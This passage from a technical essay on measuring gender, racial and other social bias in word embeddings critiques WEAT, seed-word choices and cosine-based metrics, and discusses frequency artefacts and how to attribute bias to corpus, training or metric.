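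Published tests use longer lists, usually at least eight words, so their effect size is not automatically 2. The one-word case still shows, in extreme form, that the effect size does not measure how large a difference is. The reversal between "masculine" and "man" is a separate problem caused by the choice of attribute words, and longer lists do not necessarily prevent it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that WEAT overestimates bias, and Schröder and colleagues proved that it can also miss bias. In the earlier worked example, the scores were 0.10, 0.06, −0.04 and −0.08, and the effect size was 1.67. Adding 0.2 to every score makes all four words lean male, but the effect size stays the same because WEAT measures only the difference between the lists. Opposite leanings within a list can also cancel out. If each list contained one word at 0.3 and one at −0.3, the effect size would be zero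 even though every word would be strongly gendered. A high WEAT score is therefore better evidence of bias than a low score is of its absence.

### The choice of seed words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of seed words from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a corpus, and six borrowed from the social sciences. Some papers used more than one of these sources. Authors did not always explain their choices, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

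Some word lists contain the stereotype they are meant to detect. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so any test that uses it to measure whether women are associated with housework would partly compare words for women with themselves. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The unpleasant words in a widely used test include "cancer", "jail" and "poverty". A group that suffers more from poverty will probably score as less pleasant, even if everyone writes about it sympathetically.

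Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of words matters by training SGNS vectors on newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and two collections of book reviews. They repeated the training on 20 random resamples of each corpus to separate the effect of the words from chance. In one experiment, they took several published lists of female words and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in reviews of romances and in reviews of history and biography. The results were similar across lists for romances but varied widely for history and biography. A literary scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could therefore find a large difference or no significant difference, depending on the list.

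Lists of names were a particular problem. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that separates two lists, then measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were on a scale from 0 to 1. Female and male lists scored 0.91. Lists of Black and White American surnames scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method also depends on how the words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno paired the same gendered words at random, the single dominant direction disappeared. For words about social class, random pairs gave a stronger main direction than deliberate ones such as richest–poorest. So a strong main direction is not proof that the method has found the intended concept. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated the study and got the same results.

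In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2020) randomly removed a quarter of the words that defined each group, 500 times over, and the average results hardly changed. Even removing three quarters rarely reversed a bias. This shows that no single word drives the result. But the remaining words came from the same list and shared its slant, so the test can't show what would happen if another researcher, with a different idea of what "unpleasant" means, had written the list.

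### Uncertainty hidden by averaging

WEAT averages over attribute words and then over target words. A target word with cosines of 0.10 and 0.10 to two male words gets the same score as one with cosines of 0.50 and −0.30, although the second case gives much less reason to expect that a third male word would also be close. The permutation test rearranges only the target words, so its p-value is weak evidence of whether a different list of attribute words would produce the same result.

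Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed several lists without averaging first. They worked with cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, and treated every pair of words as one observation. For each word that stands for a group, such as "muslim" or "she", their model estimates four average distances:

- to attributes from the stereotype about that group, such as "terrorist" for "muslim";
- to attributes from stereotypes about other groups;
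- to words about people that carry no particular stereotype;
- to neutral words, such as "hamburger".

The model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates the averages for single words and for all words together. If aᵢ is the average distance from word i to its own stereotype, then

aᵢ ~ Normal(ā, σ), with ā ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

The second expression is the prior, the assumption a Bayesian analysis starts with. Here the assumption is that the overall average ā is around 1, the distance between unrelated words. The data then narrow this down to a range of plausible values.

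Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors, and most of the ranges were wide. In all three embeddings, stereotypes about a religious group were not reliably closer to it than stereotypes about other groups were. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were about 0.6 from stereotyped occupations and about 0.9 from the control words. The distance was much the same whether the occupation was stereotypically male or female, so the gap shows that gendered words were close to occupations in general, not that there was a large bias.

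Their control words are the most useful part of the analysis because they make it possible to tell a stereotype from a general closeness between two topics. Their simulations are less persuasive. They drew random, unbiased cosines and showed that one sample had a low p-value, but they picked that sample because it was unusual, and any significance test will sometimes give a low p-value by chance. Wide ranges also do not mean there is no bias. The religion lists have only 11 attributes between them, too few to reveal a moderate difference. The analysis also does not affect the studies that found a correlation between embeddings and employment statistics across many occupations, since those do not depend on a short list of stereotypes.

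### Analogies with and without the ban

The answer "homemaker" is poor evidence of bias because it depended on a ban on returning words from the question. Other results from Nissim and colleagues suggest that lifting the ban wouldn't make analogy tests fair. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, the usual method got 74 per cent right with the ban and 21 per cent without it. Most of the new errors repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". A method that can't get from "king" to "queen" would probably also answer "doctor" for both genders, even if the vectors contained a strong stereotype, so that answer is poor evidence of neutrality.

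Bolukbasi and colleagues' own formula for generating analogies depends less on the question, but it has two settings that affect the answer. One is a limit on how far apart the two words in a pair may be, and the other is the size of the vocabulary. Here are some of the answers that Nissim and colleagues got for "man is to doctor as woman is to x" in the Google News vectors:

| Vocabulary | Limit on distance | Answer |
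|---|---|---|
| 50,000 most frequent words | 0.8 | doctors |
| 50,000 most frequent words | 0.9 | nurse |
| 50,000 most frequent words (original settings) | 1.0 | midwife |
| 50,000 most frequent words | 1.2 | woman |
| All words | 1.0 | gynecologist |

"Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so the original cut-off narrowly excluded it. Because it is unclear what the correct answer to such a question would be, nobody can tune these settings against it.

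Researchers also choose which questions to ask and which answers to print. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues whose title came from the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query, and the vectors had returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through a list of top answers and found one that seemed to show the expected prejudice but showed the opposite. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues reran the queries, several of the printed answers ranked far down the list, one of them at about 7,000th.

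### Which groups get tested

Researchers find bias only against the groups they think to test. In April 2019, Rozado searched for papers on bias in word embeddings and found 28. Gender was mentioned in 26 of them and race or ethnicity in 15. Age and religion came up only marginally, and political views not at all. Nineteen of the gender papers specifically described bias against women, and none considered bias against men.

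Rozado then screened seven published embeddings for many kinds of bias at once. For each pair of groups, such as old and young people, Rozado subtracted the combined vectors for one group from those for the other to get an axis, then projected onto it 3,623 words that an existing dictionary labels as positive or negative. Rozado calculated the rank correlation between the words' labels and their positions on the axis, and used sixteen other word lists as a check.

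Most of the embeddings associated negative words with first names common among African Americans, as earlier studies had found. They also associated negative words with old age, plain looks, working- and middle-class people, Muslims (compared with Christians) and political conservatives. On most gender axes, positive words were closer to the female end. The results were similar across embeddings (average correlation 0.77) and across word lists (0.84). The main exception was WEAT's list of 50 pleasant and unpleasant words. With that list, there was no bias on one of the gender axes where the other lists tended to favour women, and the result for religious belief was the opposite of that from most other lists.

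Rozado concludes that concern about bias against women in embeddings is perhaps overstated. The results do not support this very well, because they measure only associations with positive and negative words. An embedding could place most compliments near women and still place "programmer" near men, and a program that ranks job applicants might be affected only by the second association. A dictionary of positive and negative words also counts both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, though only the second is a criticism. Rozado checked this for political views by comparing the axis with thousands of pairs of opposites, and found that the words nearest to conservatives were mostly criticisms, such as "intolerant" and "uncooperative".

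The screening is more convincing as evidence of a gap in the research. Rozado suggests that academics' political leanings may partly explain the gap, but notes that they would not explain the neglect of bias against Muslims. Rozado also raises a simpler possibility, that later researchers followed the first studies. This fits well with the reuse of seed lists that Antoniak and Mimno documented.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, tried to avoid choosing groups in advance. Their program sorts first names into 12 clusters by their vectors, and 30,000 common words into 64 topics. For each cluster and topic, it finds the three words most strongly associated with the names. To test whether an association is due to chance, it rotates all the word vectors at random 10,000 times while leaving the names in place. This preserves the structure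 within the names and within the words but destroys any alignment between the two.

The clusters differed by race, age and gender, and one consisted of Israeli names, which an American researcher might not have thought to test. This approach can also find biases against people who belong to two groups at once. Swinger and colleagues point to image classifiers, where a high error rate for such people can go unnoticed if evaluators test each characteristic separately. In a survey, crowd workers largely recognised the associations as stereotypes that exist in society. But the program still needs a list of names, and the list used here came from the US Social Security Administration. Groups without distinctive first names, such as disabled people or the poor, would not form a cluster.

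### Alternative metrics

Schröder and colleagues set out two requirements for a bias score. It should have the same maximum and the same minimum for every choice of attribute words, because otherwise scores from different tests cannot be compared. It should also indicate no bias exactly when every target word is equally similar to all the groups. WEAT's effect size meets the first requirement but not the second.

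Direct bias, the average projection on a gender direction, has the same weakness for a different reason. Suppose that in two dimensions the differences for two gendered pairs are (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). The pairs share the first number but vary more in the second, so the principal component points along the second. A word on that line is equally close to both groups on average, yet gets the highest possible bias score. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, but Antoniak and Mimno's results for social class suggest that milder versions may occur in practice.

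To meet both requirements, Schröder and colleagues proposed SAME, short for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. For two groups with attribute lists A and B, let â and b̂ be the averages of the attribute vectors, each first scaled to length 1. The bias of a word is

b(w) = [mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B] / |â − b̂| = cos(w, â − b̂)

and the score for a list is the average of |b(w)|. With |â − b̂| = 0.5, the four science and arts words from the earlier example have biases of 0.20, 0.12, −0.08 and −0.16, and SAME is 0.14. Adding 0.2 to each WEAT score, which left the effect size at 1.67, raises SAME to 0.42. Two further numbers show what has changed. The plain average, which they call skew, rises from 0.02 to 0.42, and the standard deviation, which they call stereotype, stays at 0.15.

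| Metric | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| RIPA (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Uses dot products, so unequal frequencies do not by themselves create a bias | Needs word pairs, and suits only methods that factorise a co-occurrence matrix |
| SAME (Schröder and colleagues) | Detects a lean shared by all words, and does not let opposite leans cancel | Uses cosines, so frequency still matters |
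| Hierarchical model (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak) | Shows uncertainty and compares with control words | Gives no single number for ranking embeddings |
| Many word lists together (Rozado) | Depends less on any one list | Covers only how positive or negative the words are |
| Automatic search (Swinger and colleagues) | Needs no groups chosen in advance | Finds only groups that share distinctive names |

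The mean average cosine distance, a popular alternative from the same paper by Manzini and colleagues, can handle more than two groups, but it is worse because it averages the distances from all groups to all stereotypes without contrasting them. Its value for religion in the Reddit vectors was 0.859, and Manzini and colleagues treated the shortfall from 1 as bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that many neutral words were just as close. Schröder and colleagues advise against using this metric.

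All of these metrics still depend on someone's choice of words. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues observed in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024) that researchers kept introducing new scores to find biases that other scores missed, but rarely compared the scores.

### From vectors to applications

WEAT, RIPA and SAME are intrinsic metrics, which test the vectors themselves. Extrinsic metrics test an application that uses the vectors. Much of the research on debiasing was based on the assumption that lowering an intrinsic score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this, and tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

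They used two applications, coreference resolution and hate-speech detection. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the farmer is the one screaming, but a coreference system that associates "she" with nurses may choose the nurse. A hate-speech detector can fail a group by missing abuse aimed at it, or by flagging harmless posts about it. The extrinsic metrics were differences between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of real cases that it finds). The experiment had five steps:

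1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors on Wikipedia for coreference, or on tweets for hate speech. FastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so "childish" shares some of its vector with "child".
2. Measure bias in the vectors with WEAT.
3. Train the application on top of the vectors, without letting it change them, and measure the gap between groups.
4. Make the vectors less or more biased, either by removing up to 5 per cent of the corpus or by moving the finished vectors, and measure both again.
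5. Repeat, and calculate the correlation between WEAT and the gap.

Making some embeddings more biased was a new idea, and it gave them a wider range of scores to compare. They reported these patterns:

| Application | Word2vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive when they moved the vectors and negative when they changed the corpus | The same pattern, but stronger |
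| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation | No positive correlation; moderate negative one for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, but only when they changed the corpus |

The training method could reverse the gap. Before any changes, a detector for English tweets that used fastText was 10 percentage points more precise for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points less precise for hate speech against men.

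Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their results justify this, since they changed the WEAT scores the way a developer would, and bias in the applications did not reliably change with them. Bias in vectors may still affect applications, because WEAT has the flaws described above and a better metric might have tracked the gaps more closely. The study did not test RIPA, and its Spanish results rest on fewer data points. All the applications sort text into categories, so the study does not cover programs that generate text.

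The only consistent correlation was in coreference with word2vec, where the test and the application both involve the link between gender and careers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the clearest relationship there. It is much less obvious why a link between words for women and words for family should affect how well a program recognises abusive tweets.

Later work has mostly supported the warning. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that many studies of gender bias still reported only intrinsic metrics, and warned that better scores on these metrics could give an illusion of success. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence on newer language models as mixed. Some studies that trained a model further for a particular task found weak or negligible correlations, while others found stronger ones when they prompted the model with instructions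 or had it summarise text.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing scores that were measured in different ways. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) points to a study that measured intrinsic bias by the probability a model assigned to stereotyped sentences, but measured extrinsic bias by running a separate classifier on text the model generated. A low correlation between these scores could mean that the bias did not carry over, or only that the measurement methods differ. *Bias after Prompting* uses matching scores for both, such as how strongly the model favours a male or female pronoun for each occupation, and correlates them across occupations.

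Better matching has not settled whether intrinsic tests predict bias in a model's output. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from recent studies that intrinsic tests are not enough to show how bias will appear there. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same. It adds that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context.

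### Wrong scores and irrelevant scores

When a score fails to predict what an application does, the test may have mismeasured the vectors, or it may have correctly measured an association that the application does not use. The Spanish experiments illustrate both. An existing Spanish version of WEAT was a literal translation, and nearly all its nouns for both science and art, such as "ciencia" and "escultura", are grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to lie close together, so the scores partly reflected grammar and would have been misleading in any application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". Scores on the corrected gender test still did not correlate positively with the gap in hate-speech detection. The test may have measured a real association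 that matters little for the task, but WEAT's remaining flaws could also explain the result.

Changing the seed words and the formula helps to tell these cases apart. If an association disappears when "man" replaces "masculine", the test is at fault. If it survives several independent lists and control words, the vectors probably do contain it, but only a test of the application can show whether it matters there. Researchers can also create a bias of known size and see which metrics detect it. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues did this by simulating the training of language models, and found that intrinsic measures differed in stability and accuracy.

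Suresh and Guttag's definition of evaluation bias covers both kinds of failure, because it concerns whether the test data and the metric fit the intended use, but the two need very different fixes. A better formula or word list can correct a wrong score, but no change to WEAT will make a link between words for women and words for family informative about abusive tweets.

Whether a test is relevant to an application matters only to people who have an application in mind. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good descriptive measure for social science. Even for that purpose, the score has to describe the vectors accurately, so seed words and word frequency matter as much to a historian as to a developer.

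## Why bias is hard to locate in the pipeline

Even a test that measures an embedding correctly gives only one number, which is the output of the whole pipeline:

score = metric(training(corpus(society)))

Here corpus(society) is the text that someone selected and prepared. A researcher can also inspect the corpus or the vectors directly, but needs another metric to measure how biased they are. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for example, had to assume a scale factor before they could compare text with vectors.

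Different faults can produce the same bias score. If a word has a lean of 0.2 in the text, training doubles it and the metric triples the result, the score is 1.2. A lean of 0.4 that training left unchanged would also give 1.2. Even if all three factors were known, they would not show how much of the score each stage contributed. In the first case, the score would fall by 0.6 without the doubling, by 0.8 without the tripling and by the full 1.2 without the lean in the text. These drops can't be each stage's share of the score, because they add up to 2.6.

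The only way to find what a stage contributes is to change that stage and hold the others fixed. For two corpora c₁ and c₀, the effect of the corpus is

metric(training(c₁)) − metric(training(c₀))

The answer depends on the alternative corpus, and it holds only for the training method and metric used. Brunet and colleagues' document tracing has the same limits, since it gives an article's effect on one metric in one kind of vector. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point about tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so asking what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained is different from asking how each example affected one particular run. They note that researchers often confuse the two questions.

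Society is the hardest stage to vary on its own. Researchers cannot, for example, increase the number of male nurses in the twentieth century while keeping its newspapers the same. Studies that compare decades or countries come closest, but the texts differ along with the societies.

### Bias in shuffled text

Word frequency shows how hard it is to assign a bias to one stage. In published embeddings, common words tend to lean male. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, compared each word's cosines with eight female and eight male words, and counted how many words were closer to the male ones:

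| Most frequent words | Male-leaning in GloVe | Male-leaning in fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

They took this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English, which would make it a historical bias.

Valentini and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern and tested whether it came from the associations in the text. They trained SGNS and GloVe on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion words, and scored the 222,144 words that occurred at least 100 times, using the same 16 gendered words. Then they shuffled the words of the corpus, trained new vectors and scored every word again. They did this five times and averaged the scores.

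Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys its context. "Nurse" is then no more likely to appear near "she" than near "he", apart from chance, so the correct gender score for every word is zero. These were the average scores:

| Score | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, SGNS vectors | Strongly male | Slightly male |
| Cosine, GloVe vectors | Strongly male | Female |
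| PMI difference, no vectors | Slightly male | Slightly male |

With both kinds of vectors, the male lean grew with frequency. For words that occurred more than about 10,000 times, it was large relative to how much the scores of equally common words varied. The PMI difference showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it was also slightly different from zero.

The number of common words that lean male is poor evidence of a masculine default in English, because common words also lean male in text without any associations. Such a default may still exist. Other results from the 2022 study are harder to explain by frequency. Among common words with a clear lean, those that leaned female formed groups such as beauty and cooking, while those that leaned male formed groups such as engineering and sport.

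### Corpus, training or metric

In the Wikipedia corpus, "he" is more than three times as common as "she". All eight male words together occur 24.8 million times, about three times as often as the eight female ones. Pronouns account for most of this gap, and "female" and "girl" are in fact more common than "male" and "boy". The result from shuffled text fits at least three labels:

| Label | The fault | What should remove the effect |
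|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | The text mentions men more often than women | A corpus in which the gendered words are equally common |
| Algorithmic bias | Training arranges words by frequency, although the text contains no associations | Vectors that do not encode frequency |
| Evaluation bias | The cosine score treats closeness in frequency as closeness in meaning | A score that ignores frequency |

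Each label names something the effect depends on. If "he" and "she" were equally common, encoding frequency in the vectors would not favor either pronoun. If the vectors did not encode frequency, the difference in how often the pronouns occur would not affect the cosines. Historical bias could be a fourth label, since that difference may exist partly because society has paid more attention to men.

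Valentini and colleagues argue that shuffled text contains no gender associations, so the dependence on word frequency must come from "the metric itself". In their view, a bias metric should depend only on which words occur together, not on how common each word is. They accept that the difference in frequency between "he" and "she" is also a bias, but a separate one that counting words can measure.

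The argument does rule out associations in the text as the source. But "the metric" in this argument means everything between the text and the score, including training as well as the cosine. The comparison with PMI can't separate the effect of training from that of the cosine, because the PMI score uses no vectors and so replaces both at once. Separating them requires changing either the formula or the vectors while keeping the other fixed.

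*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same group, replaced cosine with a measure based on the straight-line distance between vectors. In shuffled text, the similarity of two words still depended heavily on their frequencies. The two main directions of variation in the vectors also followed frequency. The distortion appeared in all 78 combinations of training method and settings that the paper tested, including different window sizes and numbers of random context words. The paper therefore attributes the effect to the embeddings. This is compatible with the group's other paper, which uses "the metric" in a sense that includes the embeddings.

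The mathematics of SGNS also suggests that the male lean comes from training. In a very large shuffled corpus, the PMI of every pair is close to zero, so a perfect fit would make every dot product equal to −log k. The simplest way to achieve this is to give every word the same vector, which would make all cosines 1 and all gender scores zero. The male lean must therefore arise because real training does not reach this fit.

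Valentini, Sosa and colleagues examined the SGNS vectors after each pass through the shuffled text. After one pass, the vectors of rare words were still fairly similar, probably because they had barely moved from their starting values. After more passes, the vectors differed mainly by word frequency.

In GloVe, the constants bᵢ and dⱼ could fit all the co-occurrence counts in shuffled text, leaving the vectors nothing to represent. Training does not guarantee this, so the vectors can end up encoding frequency too.

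In ordinary text, the use of cosine similarity also makes WEAT unreliable when attribute words differ in frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this flaw affects GloVe as well as SGNS. Shuffled text would not reveal it if the embeddings fit the text perfectly, because all the vectors would be the same.

Algorithmic bias is therefore the best label for the shuffled result if a corpus with more "he" than "she" is acceptable. Someone who thinks an encyclopedia should mention women as often as men has equally good reason to call it representation bias. The experiment can't settle which label is right, because that depends on what the corpus should be like.

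### Making "he" rarer

In the companion paper, Valentini and colleagues also changed word frequencies in unshuffled text. They measured bias with just two words, "she" and "he". They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" to reduce its count from nearly 12 million to about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. The count of "she" fell only slightly, from about 3.5 million to 3.3 million.

Deleting sentences at random should not change which words go with "he". In the invented corpus from the beginning, reducing the 30,000 words near "he" to 3,000 would also reduce the expected number of occurrences of "nurse" among them from 30 to 3. The rate would stay at 0.1 per cent and the PMI difference at log 4. A good bias score should not change much either, but the cosine scores of 4,384 words did:

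- With SGNS, the most frequent words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, and the others hardly changed.
- With fastText, words of every frequency moved towards "she", until all of them leaned female.
- With GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and rare words towards the rarer one.

When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" in GloVe, and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". Scores for ethnicity (based on "african" and "european") and for wealth ("rich" and "poor") were similarly unstable.

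This is strong evidence, though the experiment does not perfectly isolate frequency. Deleting a sentence also removes its other words, so the contexts of "battle" changed too. This could account for some of the movement, but it is hard to see how it would make "lioness" score as male. Valentini and colleagues also ran the experiment with "she" made rarer instead. The results for SGNS and GloVe were consistent with the first experiment, but the researchers have no explanation for why those for fastText were not.

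They suggest choosing seed words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Both are hard to do with long seed lists, because each word has its own frequency.

### When frequency mimics prejudice

The best evidence for historical bias is that embedding scores match something outside the text, such as a census or a survey. Frequency can produce a match of this kind too. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a shared word2vec model, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much closer Black names were to unpleasant words than White names were, and compared the results with five measures related to racial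 prejudice. They then repeated the comparison with an adjustment for how common the Black names were, as a share of all the names in the test:

| Measure | Relationship with WEAT | After adjusting for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

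All the relationships in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right column are. The negative signs are themselves a reason for caution, because they mean that areas with more racial resentment had less biased tweets according to WEAT.

van Loon and colleagues explain the pattern in two steps. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative words, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. Black names are also rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live. WEAT therefore found more bias in those areas, whatever people there wrote about Black Americans.

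The adjustment doesn't prove that the tweets contained no prejudice. The figure for segregation, −0.12, matches the one found after adjusting for standard factors such as poverty and education, which was significant. Name frequency may also be related to real attitudes. If people who know few Black people tend to be more prejudiced, adjusting for the frequency of Black names would remove part of a real relationship.

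This problem is most likely to affect comparisons between corpora, because the frequencies of the seed words can differ between decades or languages. Comparing occupations within one embedding is safer, because it measures every occupation against the same "she" and "he". Frequency would then produce a false match with the census only if the job titles that appear most often in the text were mostly for jobs held by men.

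### Why the order of changes matters

Changing one stage at a time still may not give a single answer. Suppose that a researcher trains methods A and B on an original corpus and on a balanced one, and gets these bias scores:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Balanced corpus | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Going from the original corpus with method A to the balanced corpus with method B reduces the score from 1.2 to 0.4. If the researcher changes the corpus first, the score falls to 0.5 and then to 0.4, so the corpus accounts for 0.7 of the drop and the method for 0.1. If the researcher changes the method first, the score falls to 0.8 and then to 0.4, so each accounts for 0.4. The corpus is therefore responsible for 88 per cent or 50 per cent of the improvement, depending on which change comes first.

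The accounts differ because the two changes interact. Switching methods lowers the score by 0.4 on the original corpus but by only 0.1 on the balanced one. The 0.3 difference is a reduction that either change produces on its own, so it is attributed to whichever change is made first.

Banks have the same problem when they try to explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. Analysts replace one input at a time and record how the forecast changes. Mei and Lin (2026) show in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* that these changes add up exactly to the total difference. But when inputs interact, the size of each change generally depends on the order in which analysts replace them, so an exact sum doesn't show that the amount attributed to each input is right.

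One solution is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all possible orders. In the example, the corpus gets (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 and the method gets (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. This needs a score for every combination of choices, or 2ᵏ scores for k stages with two options each. Two corpora, two training methods, two sets of seed words and two formulas would require 16 scores but only four trained embeddings, because the tests can reuse the vectors.

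Averaging makes the result independent of the order by dividing the 0.3 equally between the corpus and the method. This equal split is a convention and does not show what caused the bias.

Mei and Lin add that every combination must be possible to run and interpret. The comparison between PMI and cosine scores fails this condition, since the PMI score has no vectors and nobody can combine its formula with SGNS training. Mei and Lin advise treating such dependent inputs as a single input. In the shuffling experiment, this means treating training and cosine as one input, as Valentini and colleagues in effect did when they blamed "the metric".

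Shapley values also explain only the difference between two runs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which uses them to explain why a model performs worse on new data, proves that anything that stays the same gets a share of zero. If a researcher changed only the method in the example, the corpus would get no share, even if it caused all the remaining bias. To explain the original 1.2, the researcher would need an unbiased alternative for every stage.

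The choice of alternative can determine the result. In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) used an extended Shapley value to divide responsibility between data and algorithm. They trained a simple classifier to recognise gender from 1,000 photographs, of which 21 per cent showed women and 5 per cent showed Black people. The classifier was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for White men than for Black women. Their method attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

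This apparently clear result against the algorithm comes from comparing it with an imaginary algorithm that is perfectly fair whatever data it learns from. The calculation also used only random subsets of the same unbalanced photographs, so it never tested the effect of a balanced collection. Yona and colleagues suggest that a classifier that always gives the same answer could serve as the fair alternative. But one that called everyone a man would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, so random guessing would suit their measure better.

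### No neutral corpus

For word embeddings, it is unclear what an unbiased alternative would be. A corpus could be called neutral if each occupation appears equally often with women and men, or if it matches the workforce. If nine out of ten nurses are women and the two pronouns are equally common overall, a matching corpus would have a PMI difference of log 9, or about 2.2, for "nurse". Wikipedia's value of 1.32 is 0.88 too low by that standard, but 1.32 too high compared with an even split.

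Shuffling a text removes the associations between words but keeps the gap in how often they appear, and the result is useless as a model of how people should write. No training method is neutral either, because every learner needs some inductive bias.

Valentini and colleagues point out that there is no list of words with known amounts of bias to check the metric against, so they left the training programs on their default settings instead of tuning them. Human ratings are only a partial substitute for such a list, because they reflect how people perceive a word, not how a particular corpus uses it.

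### What controlled corpora can settle

Researchers who construct a corpus can know the true associations in it. In shuffled text, the simplest case, the true association is zero. A more informative test would add associations of known strength to shuffled text. For example, a researcher could place a rare word and a common word each four times as often near "she" as near "he". The PMI difference should be log 4 for both words. If their cosine scores differed, frequency would be distorting them. Applying several formulas to the same vectors would show how much the choice of formula matters.

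Such a corpus would still be too simple to show everything training does. In the compression example, "radiographer" became associated with women because it shared a context with "nurse" and "midwife". Shuffled words have no meaningful contexts to share, so a test of this effect would have to include groups of related words. Even a realistic artificial corpus can show only what a method does to a known bias, not how much bias a real corpus contains or what society contributed to it.

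Researchers have built controlled data for other kinds of model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues about a framework that generates biased synthetic data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies language models trained on text written by other models or by earlier versions of themselves. It selects a balanced set of 27,752 biographies from about 300,000 real ones, in which some professions are far more common than others, so that this imbalance doesn't obscure the effect of repeated training.

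*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) scores the same generated text in three ways: by counting stereotyped pairings with pronouns, by comparing embeddings, and by training a classifier to predict gender associations. When such scores differ, the difference comes from the metrics, since the text is the same.

The study closest to the two-by-two example is *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which examined where large language models get cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when the same odds are given as a survival rate or a death rate. The researchers took two models already trained on large general corpora (pretraining) and trained each further on each of two sets of instructions (fine-tuning). They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured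 32 biases.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. On a measure of how well the models form groups, where 1 is a perfect score, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest of these scores indicates weak separation. The two pretrained models also differed in both architecture and training text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the algorithm. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora to separate them, but ruled it out as too expensive.

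Biderman and colleagues write that the field as a whole lacks studies that quantitatively connect imbalances in data to bias in models across the whole pipeline. Their example is a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportions given by US labour statistics. Using the same percentages in the training images does not achieve this, and nobody knows how to calculate the percentages that would.

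Computing time is a much smaller obstacle for word embeddings. Valentini and colleagues trained theirs on a desktop computer with a four-core processor, and one pass of SGNS through Wikipedia took about two hours. A researcher could train several methods on several versions of a corpus, with many seeds each, and publish the full table of scores so readers can see how much the answer depends on the order.

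## What attempts to remove bias reveal about its source

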